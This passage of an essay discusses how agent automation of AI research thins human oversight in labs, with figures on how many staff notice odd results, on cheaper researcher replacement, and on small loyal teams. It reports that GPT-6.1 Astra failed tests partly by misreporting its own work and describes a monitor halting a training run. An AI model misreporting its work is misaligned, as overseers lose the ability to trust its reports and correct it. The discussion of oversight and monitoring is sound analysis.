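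When agents do more of the work, fewer people see each odd result. In the earlier example, where one employee in ten would pursue such a result, the chance that somebody does falls from about 88% when 20 people see it to 41% when five do. People may also respond too slowly, since an agent can do a great deal in a few hours. During the OpenAI incident on 20 September, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

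Automation also makes resignation a weaker threat. If AI systems cut the cost of replacing a leading researcher from $10 million to $2 million, the expected cost of departures among the ten objectors in the earlier example would fall to $4 million. The company would then ignore them to avoid a delay that costs $8 million.

Concerned staff can use the same tools, however. If agents could reword thousands of test requests and sort the answers, the engineer's check might take an afternoon, and she would not need to ask for a week. With agents, ten people could also review far more records than they could read themselves. But they would have to trust the agents' reports, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests partly because it misreported its own work.

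A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay worried that automation might let a company, perhaps wanting to prevent leaks, run its most advanced project with a tiny trusted group. If the company's leaders chose that group for loyalty, a whistleblower law would protect hardly anyone, and most of the staff concerned about safety would not know what the project was doing.
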